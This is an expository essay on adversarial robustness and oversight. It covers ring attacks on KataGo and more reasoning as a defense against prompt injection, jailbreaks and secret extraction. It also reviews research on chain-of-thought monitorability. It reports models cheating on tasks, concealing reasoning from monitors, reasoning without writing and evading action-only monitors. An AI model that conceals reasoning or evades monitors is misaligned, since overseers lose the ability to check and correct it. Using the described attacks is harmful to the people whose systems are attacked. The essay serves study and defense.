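To test the network without search, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. The ring is closed in one position and broken in the other, but the player who is ahead, the best move and the safety of every group stay the same. Many KataGo networks evaluate the two positions very differently, so the ring itself distorts the evaluation. The activations diverge most clearly in a few of the 256 channels at layer 26. A later network trained on ring positions differs from the attacked one in the same channels. Wang and colleagues compared these activations but did not change them, so the cause may lie in an earlier layer.

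To test the search, a Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. When KataGo searched these positions with 5,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in two of the ten. It did so in five with 50,000 visits, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

If the explanation is right, KataGo should need more search to avoid traps that take longer to close, because the search has to reach the capture before the values become correct. In six positions where the capture came three moves after the losing move, KataGo solved five with 500,000 visits and the sixth with 2.5 million. The final adversary, which had trained against longer searches, set slower traps. In its wins against 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in games against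 much shorter searches. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move every time when given 1 billion visits per position.

This limits the benefit of averaging in MCTS. Silver and colleagues suggested that a network's errors tend to cancel in a large subtree, but they can cancel only if some are too high and others too low. The network makes the same error in nearly every position that still contains the ring, so averaging a million evaluations changes little.

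The results do not show how much of KataGo's error comes from the value head and how much from the policy head, which may give the saving move such a low prior that the search hardly tries it. The fall in the adversary's win rate is also an imperfect measure of how much search improves KataGo's judgment. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search, and these predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. In four of the ten adversary's losses that the expert examined, the adversary could have captured the ring but let it escape, partly because it mispredicted KataGo's replies. A better attacker might therefore win more often against long searches.

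An overseer who read the whole search tree in one of these games would find priors, visits and values that all indicated an easy win for KataGo. The tree contains no independent check, because every value in it comes from the same network. A useful check has to come from outside, such as from a person looking at the board or from another network. In 250 games against the first adversary, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%, although it won only three. The adversary's value head estimated the adversary's chance at 98.6%, close to the 98.8% of games it won.

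### Three defenses and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of the engine's training games to start from ring positions. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a later network. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense at a later stage and added two more. They expected Go to be an easy case because the engines are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and resisting attacks does not conflict with playing well. They wanted an engine that doesn't make game-losing mistakes a person would avoid, takes a lot of compute to train an adversary against, and can overcome its remaining weaknesses with more search.

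The first defense was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which continued through 2023 and into 2024. The second was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a new engine with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighboring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups. A vision transformer can pass information directly between distant parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the new engine plays at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits.

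The table shows how new adversaries did against each defense. The last column compares the adversary's training computation with the victim's, where Tseng and colleagues give that comparison.

| Defense | Attack | Victim's visits | Win rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | |
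| Nine rounds | Final adversary of the contest | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% | |

In the attack without a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking a stone back. All the other attacks in the table capture rings, which vary in size and in the stones inside them. These variations matter little to a person defending against the attacks. The defended networks had evidently learned to handle particular kinds of ring but not rings in general.

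Training against more kinds of attack might eventually work, but finding attacks takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The vision transformer also lost, so convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an engine whose only opponent plays as it does may never explore these positions. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

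Since these tests, KataGo has adopted transformer networks, in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they misread complicated fights less often. That is encouraging, but AI Sensei sells analysis based on KataGo, and ordinary games don't test the new network as an adversary trained against it would. A 2025 entry in KataGo's *Extra Networks* still described very large groups and races to capture as weak points of Go networks in general.

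Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a 2026 match. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), he received a two-stone handicap and extra time because people can no longer compete with top engines on even terms. He apparently did not use a ring attack, so the match provides little evidence about KataGo's weakness to such attacks.

### More reasoning as a defense for language models

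Developers can let a reasoning model write more before it answers, much as they can give an engine more visits. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes a model harder to attack. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, and did not train them against the attacks.

In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. Longer or more numerous attacks succeeded more often. But for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate generally fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

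More reasoning helped less with harmful requests. It made the models clearly more resistant to a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. But when an attacking program could rewrite a request up to 25 times, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity. The program often removed any sign of harmful intent, so answering the new request may not have broken OpenAI's policy, even though the automatic grader counted the attack as a success.

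Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Longer reasoning did not always help. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the models had become stuck in unproductive loops. Difficult attacks could also have caused both the long reasoning and the failures. Attackers can also exploit a model by getting it to reason less than usual, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

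### When the reasoning is visible

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar results for 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. It also went from resisting about 60% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt to resisting about 80%. The rate of refusing harmful requests barely changed for any of the models.

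The result reversed when Wu and colleagues counted any forbidden content in the reasoning as a failure. By that measure, one model's resistance to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer.

Part of this follows from the way they counted. If each token has a probability of at least p of being forbidden, whatever came before it, the chance that at least one appears in L tokens is at least

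1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The practical risk depends on the content. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked. An injected instruction that appears in the reasoning may do no harm if the model ignores it in its final answer, but a model that can use tools while it reasons could act on the instruction before then. Hiding the reasoning from users would not prevent that action.

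### Why extra reasoning often fails on images

Attackers can also make small changes to an image that cause a model to misread it. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on such images and found that reasoning helped only slightly. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) put the attack's success rate at 46% initially and 39% with the most reasoning. They propose that extra computation helps only when training has prepared the model to process the attacked input. Otherwise, they suggest, the model can't apply its instructions to what it sees.

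McDonald and colleagues compared three image-reading models with no, some or a lot of training on attacked images. Each had to describe an image containing a written insult, while an attacker changed the pixels to make the model repeat the insult. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore text in the image. They measured resistance as the negative log probability of the insult, so higher numbers mean more resistance. After 300 attack steps, the instruction had raised resistance from 12.4 to 21.1 in the model with the most training, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 in the model with some training. The instruction did not help the model with no such training, and the attack on it succeeded.

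They also tested a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. Longer reasoning did little for its robustness until they retrained the part that processes images, and helped much more afterward. Given a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original model wrote that there was no snout and gave the wrong answer. This failure resembles KataGo's problem with rings, where more search adds more evaluations that start from the same mistake.

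### Attacks on a model's knowledge of the rules

KataGo's simulator prevents it from making illegal moves, so an attacker can exploit only how it chooses among legal ones. A language model that plays from a written list of moves also has to learn the rules, and an attacker can look for gaps in its knowledge of them.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small transformers on records of chess games. They tested whether the transformers' implicit world models, meaning what they had learned about the board and the rules, were sound. A sound model continues every legal game with a legal move. In ordinary tests, the models trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

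The strongest attacker played White. On each turn, it chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Each attack began after ten moves from a training game, and the success rate against each model was measured over 1,000 such openings. Against most models, at least one attacker forced an illegal move in nearly every game.

Models trained on millions of games by people or strong engines seemed more reliable. Against a model trained on 16 million human games with ordinary next-token prediction, the attack succeeded just under 40% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this model stays close to familiar games rather than knowing the rules better. When they replaced the familiar openings with 60 random legal moves, the attack's success rate rose to 86%.

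Some of these failures occur even without a clever attacker. When this model played Black against its own preferred moves for White, with White's illegal moves corrected, it made an illegal move in 29% of games. Many models also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. A model with a very low error rate per move can therefore still fail in many games.

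Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from each model's last layer, then chose attacking moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. This attack usually worked less well than playing random moves. For the models trained on large datasets, most of the resulting illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board, which therefore contained the information needed to reject them. They conclude that in most of the models, the probe's board has little causal influence on the chosen move. Since they examined only the last layer, the models might still use a representation of the board in earlier layers.

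### Comparing search and written reasoning

The table compares how attack success changes with more search or reasoning. The December 2023 figures for KataGo come from the researchers' project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. A visit and a token take different amounts of computation, so only the direction and rough size of each change are comparable.

| System and attack | Search or reasoning | Attack success |
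|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, ring | 4,096 to 10 million visits | 97.3% to 72% |
| KataGo December 2023, ring | 4,096 to 65,536 visits | 65% to 27% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new ring attack | 512 to 4,096 visits | 81% to 4% |
| QwQ-32B, injected instructions | 100 to 16,000 tokens | About 65% to 25% |
| QwQ-32B, extracting a secret | 100 to 16,000 tokens | About 40% to 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful requests | 100 to 16,000 tokens | About 30% throughout |
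| Version of o1, altered images | Lowest to highest setting | 46% to 39% |

The three KataGo results fit McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis, in that search helped more after the network had trained on ring positions. The evidence is only suggestive, because each row involves a different adversary, and an adversary that trained against short searches may simply do worse against long ones.

Go's exact rules give search an advantage over written reasoning. A long enough search reaches captures and finished games, where the simulator supplies the true result, so unlimited search would eventually correct any wrong evaluation. Written reasoning has no such guarantee, but it comes closest in tasks such as arithmetic, where the model can check its answer, and attack success on those tasks fell toward zero. More reasoning can't determine whether a request is allowed if the policy leaves that unclear.

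A Go attacker can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, yet new adversaries still beat all three defenses. Training a language model against known attacks will probably leave even more gaps, because an attacker can send it almost any text or image. However, developers can give a language model a written warning, which helped in several of these experiments. KataGo cannot use a written explanation and needs new training, even though a short one can teach a beginner to protect rings.

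The attacks on KataGo were also much more intensive. The ring adversary took about 2,200 days of processor time to train and could query the victim's network as often as it needed. Against language models, Wu and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts, and Zaremba and colleagues' attacking program had at most 25 attempts at each goal. In Go, defending against a fixed attack was easy, but new adversaries kept succeeding. Reasoning may therefore be a weaker defense against a determined attacker than the language model results suggest. For a closer comparison, researchers could train an attacker against one reasoning model and gradually raise the model's reasoning limit, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo's visits.

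## What overseers can read in search trees, activations and written reasoning

An engine's search tree shows which lines the program examined and how the network scored them, though the scores can all be wrong, as they were in the ring attacks on KataGo. To learn why the network gave those scores, a person has to look at its activations. A language model has no search tree, so its overseers have to work from its actions, activations and written reasoning.

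### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Even a correct search tree can puzzle a strong player. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) discusses a position in which AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. A grandmaster who studied the position wanted to move the bishop straight to e3. Both routes lead to the same position, except that AlphaZero's route leaves Black's pawn on h6 and Black's king more exposed. In one line AlphaZero examined, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stands better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

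The tree contains all of these moves, but nothing in it marks the pawn as the reason for them. Schut and colleagues looked for such reasons in the network's activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that probes can recover many human chess concepts from the network, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that people did not already have, so they had no labels to train a probe on and used the search tree instead.

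1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. These positions are likely to involve ideas that the network learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took AlphaZero's preferred line from the search tree, along with several inferior lines.
3. They looked for a direction *v* in the activations that separates the preferred line from the inferior ones, using as few nonzero entries as possible. The requirement is v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every t, where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the inferior line. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.
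4. They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right moves in such positions, could learn the concept from examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. They checked whether *v* was easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

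| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 after them. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because four people is a very small sample. They also note that the lessons may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have tested this. The researchers did use that control in step 4, where the student network learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept.

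*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a test of whether directions found this way influence play. When the researchers strengthened a concept's direction in the activations, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on the matching theme, and the most accurate directions helped most. People had already labeled these themes, so the test is stronger evidence for the method than for any particular new concept.

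The study needed the activations to show which positions belonged together and the search tree to supply the lines that the grandmasters studied. Neither contained a description of the concept in words, so Schut and colleagues wrote their own, which they warn may miss part of the idea. Researchers can therefore locate a concept and teach it without being able to say exactly what it is.

### Written reasoning in place of a tree

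Written reasoning is the closest thing a language model has to a search tree, and it is valuable to overseers. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), describes monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the reasoning do far better than those that see only actions and final outputs.

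*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, performs equally well and is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. A weak monitor also gets better at overseeing a strong model when given more computing time, and it improves faster if it can read the strong model's reasoning.

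Unlike the visit counts in a search tree, a model's written reasoning doesn't have to determine the final choice. Researchers can test whether the reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, and the researcher asks again with a remark that an expert favors C. If the model now answers C much more often than it would by chance, the hint influenced it. The reasoning is unfaithful if it leaves out the hint and derives C as though from the question alone, because it then does not report what produced the answer.

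*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores two properties that a reader can judge from the text. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The statement "I checked the figures and they add up" is legible but has poor coverage, because it leaves out the checking. Neither score measures faithfulness, so a full derivation of C would do well on both even if the model took the answer from the hint and wrote the derivation to justify it. The scores are meant to give early warning that a model's reasoning is becoming unreadable or disappearing from the text.

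### Tasks that a model can't do without writing

A model can use a hint without writing anything down, so hint tests examine written reasoning where the model needs it least. Harder tasks may be different, because a model has to write down intermediate results when a task takes more dependent steps than one forward pass can perform.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) builds on this argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's version allows a model to do harmless work in its activations as long as it cannot do dangerous work there, so the text need not be a faithful account of everything the model computes. The latent planning that Hanna and Ameisen found, which mostly reached only a few words ahead, would not undermine such a case.

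Oversight based on written reasoning would weaken if the model stopped writing its reasoning down or wrote it in a code that overseers cannot read. Evaluators can easily test the first possibility by forbidding written reasoning and checking whether the model can still do the dangerous task. If it fails under conditions that give it a fair chance, the developer does not have to prove that the model never reasons in its activations.

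A safety case that relies on a model's written reasoning applies only to that model at the time it was tested. A new model that can do more within a forward pass may no longer need written reasoning for the same task, so evaluators have to repeat the test.

### How training could make reasoning unreadable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for oversight that depends on how developers currently train their models. A language model first learns from human text, so it starts out reasoning in human language. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct results regardless of how the reasoning is written. With enough of this training, the reasoning may drift away from language people can follow.

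Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less informative by rewarding reasoning that looks good, because the model may learn to produce it without changing how it decides. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out such training, since rewarding good steps might also make a model reason more safely.

Some of the pressure on written reasoning is indirect. A developer may score only the final answers, for example on whether people like them. But the same weights produce the answers and the reasoning, so a model that learns to make its answers sound agreeable may begin to write agreeable reasoning too. Pressure can also build up over several generations of models. Suppose developers read the reasoning to find training tasks on which a model cheats, fix those tasks and train again. They never penalize a model for admitting that it cheated, but over many rounds the forms of cheating that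 survive will be the ones the reasoning does not reveal.

Monitoring needs more than readable text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes it as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. That condition fails if the monitor is too weak or cooperates with the model it monitors. Each condition has an indicator, and when several indicators show a problem, the earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

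### What changed in 2026

In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. It described how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective countermeasures. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its pre-release tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI published a shorter account at the same time, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

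The clearest change is in how much models can do without writing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, AISI had models solve mathematics problems without written working and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition-level student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. These times are estimates of difficulty, and solving mathematics problems is different from planning something dangerous. Still, any safety case that relied on a model needing to write out its working for a 20-minute problem would have failed with this model.

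AISI also tested controllability, meaning how well a model can shape its written reasoning when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low controllability in all the frontier reasoning models it tested. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't keep a topic out of its reasoning on request should also find it hard to hide a plan. By December, according to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but they still had trouble keeping it out when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The result applies only to models explicitly instructed to do this, and AISI has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

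Recent models also avoided detection more often than earlier ones when the monitor saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own. It does not think other methods can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured the same two abilities, working without written reasoning and controlling that reasoning. They also examined which parts of a model's development increase each ability.

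The ability to work without writing improves as a base model's perplexity falls. A base model is a language model that has learned from text but has not yet had further training. Perplexity measures how well it predicts that text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ)),

where n is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options each time. Training on text is designed to lower this number. The loss of monitorability is therefore a side effect of making models better in general, and developers can't avoid it just by not training models to hide things.

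Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can also increase controllability. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the largest scale tested, but the two studies measured different things. A model may be able to control its reasoning when asked and still write openly the rest of the time, so the findings can both be true. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

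draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity and work without writing are strongly correlated, and asks all the leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models. The essay also discusses changes of design, including reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. It can therefore carry out more dependent steps without writing, which weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write.

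Looping can also affect monitorability in ways that are hard to notice from outside. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared the same models at different numbers of loops on eight tasks. On most tasks, the models wrote about as much with eight loops as with four. Changes in monitorability between the two settings were not significantly related to changes in the length of the reasoning or in performance. Overseers therefore can't assume that a looped model has written down as much of its reasoning as usual just because the text is a normal length.

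The debate about GPT-6 Astra began when OpenAI released it. In September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In a 2025 paper with Korbak, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a long chapter on monitorability, with tests under ordinary and adversarial conditions and an outside evaluation by AISI.

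### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Training can also make written reasoning more useful to overseers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its own output. The paper measures this by mutual information, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. It is zero if a reader could guess the output equally well without the reasoning.

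The method uses no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor: one had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to conceal things from a monitor it was trained against, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the training made it easier for monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses.

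This is encouraging because the reward does not depend on the reasoning looking harmless. But reasoning can help a reader predict an answer without showing where it came from. In the example with the hint, a neat derivation of C would let a reader predict C perfectly, even if the model took C from the hint. The method should therefore help overseers more with predicting what a model is about to do than with understanding why. It also can't force a model to write down work it can do in its activations.

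### Whether Queen's explanations are its reasons

Queen, a chess-playing language model that Bhaskar and colleagues built on top of a Leela network, outputs a move, the line it predicts and an explanation in ordinary language of why the alternatives are worse. A search tree contains no such explanation.

Added connections let Queen draw on Leela's activations for all 64 squares as it generates each word. The researchers trained these connections on questions written by a program that could check the answers. The first questions were about where the pieces stood, and the next were about which moves, captures and checks were possible. Later questions covered the same topics for the position after up to eight further moves. On new questions, the model was right 99.97% of the time about where pieces stood in current and future positions. For possible moves and interactions, it was right 98.97%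 of the time in the current position and 96.07% in future ones.

The model can therefore read facts about the board from Leela's activations very reliably. However, none of these questions were about why Leela ranks one move above another, and no program could have checked the answers to questions of that kind.

The next seven rounds of training also left the reasons unchecked, because Stockfish evaluated only the moves in each new explanation. An explanation that gave a false reason for a good move could pass this filter and become training data for the next round.

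That seems to have happened. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade explanations from 1 to 5. Queen scored 3.51 for its choice of lines to discuss, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored only 2.76 for its use of chess concepts, which includes whether it invents them, against 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol means little because that model was grading its own explanations. But Queen's low score fits the way it learned, and the researchers suggest that invented motifs can spread from one round to the next.

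The researchers also ran one check on whether the explanations are mere rationalizations, since Queen might have learned to copy the move that Leela's policy head prefers and then write a justification for it. They took 1,000 positions in which at least five moves had winning chances within 3% of the best. Queen chose Leela's top move in 462 of them, another of Leela's top five moves in 391, and some other move in 147.

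This result is good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show that Queen's written reasons are what determined its moves. When five moves are almost equally good, a small disturbance can change which one comes first, so Queen's choice could differ from Leela's for no reason that Queen could put into words. Queen could also pick its move by some process of its own and generate the written reasons afterward.

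Other experiments could test Queen's stated reasons more directly. Queen writes its explanation before it states its final move, so researchers could replace a reason partway through and see whether the move changes. They could also alter a feature inside the network, as Lin and colleagues did in another Leela network with the feature recording that a rook did not defend a square. If Queen's explanation mentions the undefended square, altering the corresponding feature should change both the explanation and the move. If only the explanation changes, the stated reason did not determine the move.

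### Monitors that read activations

Overseers can read a model's activations instead of its text while it works. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system the company uses to monitor its own models in internal use. Activation probes form the first layer. The later layers are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates further, and an automated investigation, after which human responders can step in.

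It makes sense to run probes first because they use activations the model has already computed. A probe therefore adds very little work and can run all the time, while a reviewer that is itself a large model needs much more computation. A probe can also respond to something the model never writes down. But it detects only what its designers thought to label, and it gives a score with no explanation, so overseers need another method to find out what a high score means.

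A translator that turns activations into sentences would be easier to use. Queen does roughly this for Leela, which is possible in chess because researchers could check millions of answers about pieces and moves against the rules. With a language model, a developer can check whether a translator correctly recovers a word from the prompt, but has no record of the model's plans against which to check a description of them. Queen's invented motifs show that a translator can also produce fluent but unsupported statements.

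Even an accurate reading may describe something the model does not use. For example, the maze agents that Luo and colleagues studied often represented the best move but chose a worse one. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever it finds a harmful idea in the activations would therefore sometimes flag ideas that never influence an action. That may be acceptable in a first layer of monitoring if later layers can dismiss false alarms.

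### Trees, activations and text compared

The three records have different strengths.

| | Search tree | Activations | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every position the search examined, but not the basis for its value | Everything the forward pass computed | Only what the model wrote |
| Role in the choice | Code plays the most visited move | They determine the output, but a given fact in them may go unused | Later forward passes can use the text or ignore it |
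| Legibility | Moves and numbers that a person can follow | Numbers that need probes or similar tools | Ordinary language, as long as training preserves it |
| Training pressure | Can distort the values but not the visit counts | Could move information to where a probe misses it | Can distort the text directly or indirectly |

Researchers can learn the search tree's role from the code, but they have to intervene to learn what role activations and written reasoning play. With written reasoning, for example, they can edit a step or cut the text short and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model may not have needed that step, but it may also have corrected an error introduced by the edit.

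Training does not alter the code that counts visits to each branch of a search tree. A badly trained network can send the search to the wrong branches, but the tree will still show accurately where the search went. A language model's text and activations, however, come from the weights that training adjusts, so a reward can change this record of its planning with or without changing its behavior.

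This applies to probes as much as to text. If developers trained a model until a probe stopped flagging it, the model might learn to behave better, or it might learn to represent the same plan in a form the probe can't read. Developers couldn't tell from the probe which had happened. They can reduce this risk by using some monitors only to check the model, never to train it.

Overseers can also check written reasoning and activations against each other, because the activations may contain information that the text omits. In the hint test, for instance, a probe might detect that the model is relying on the expert's remark even though the reasoning never mentions it. Bakker and Anwar tested a method that improved predictions from both text and probes, so training for more informative reasoning does not have to make the activations harder to read.
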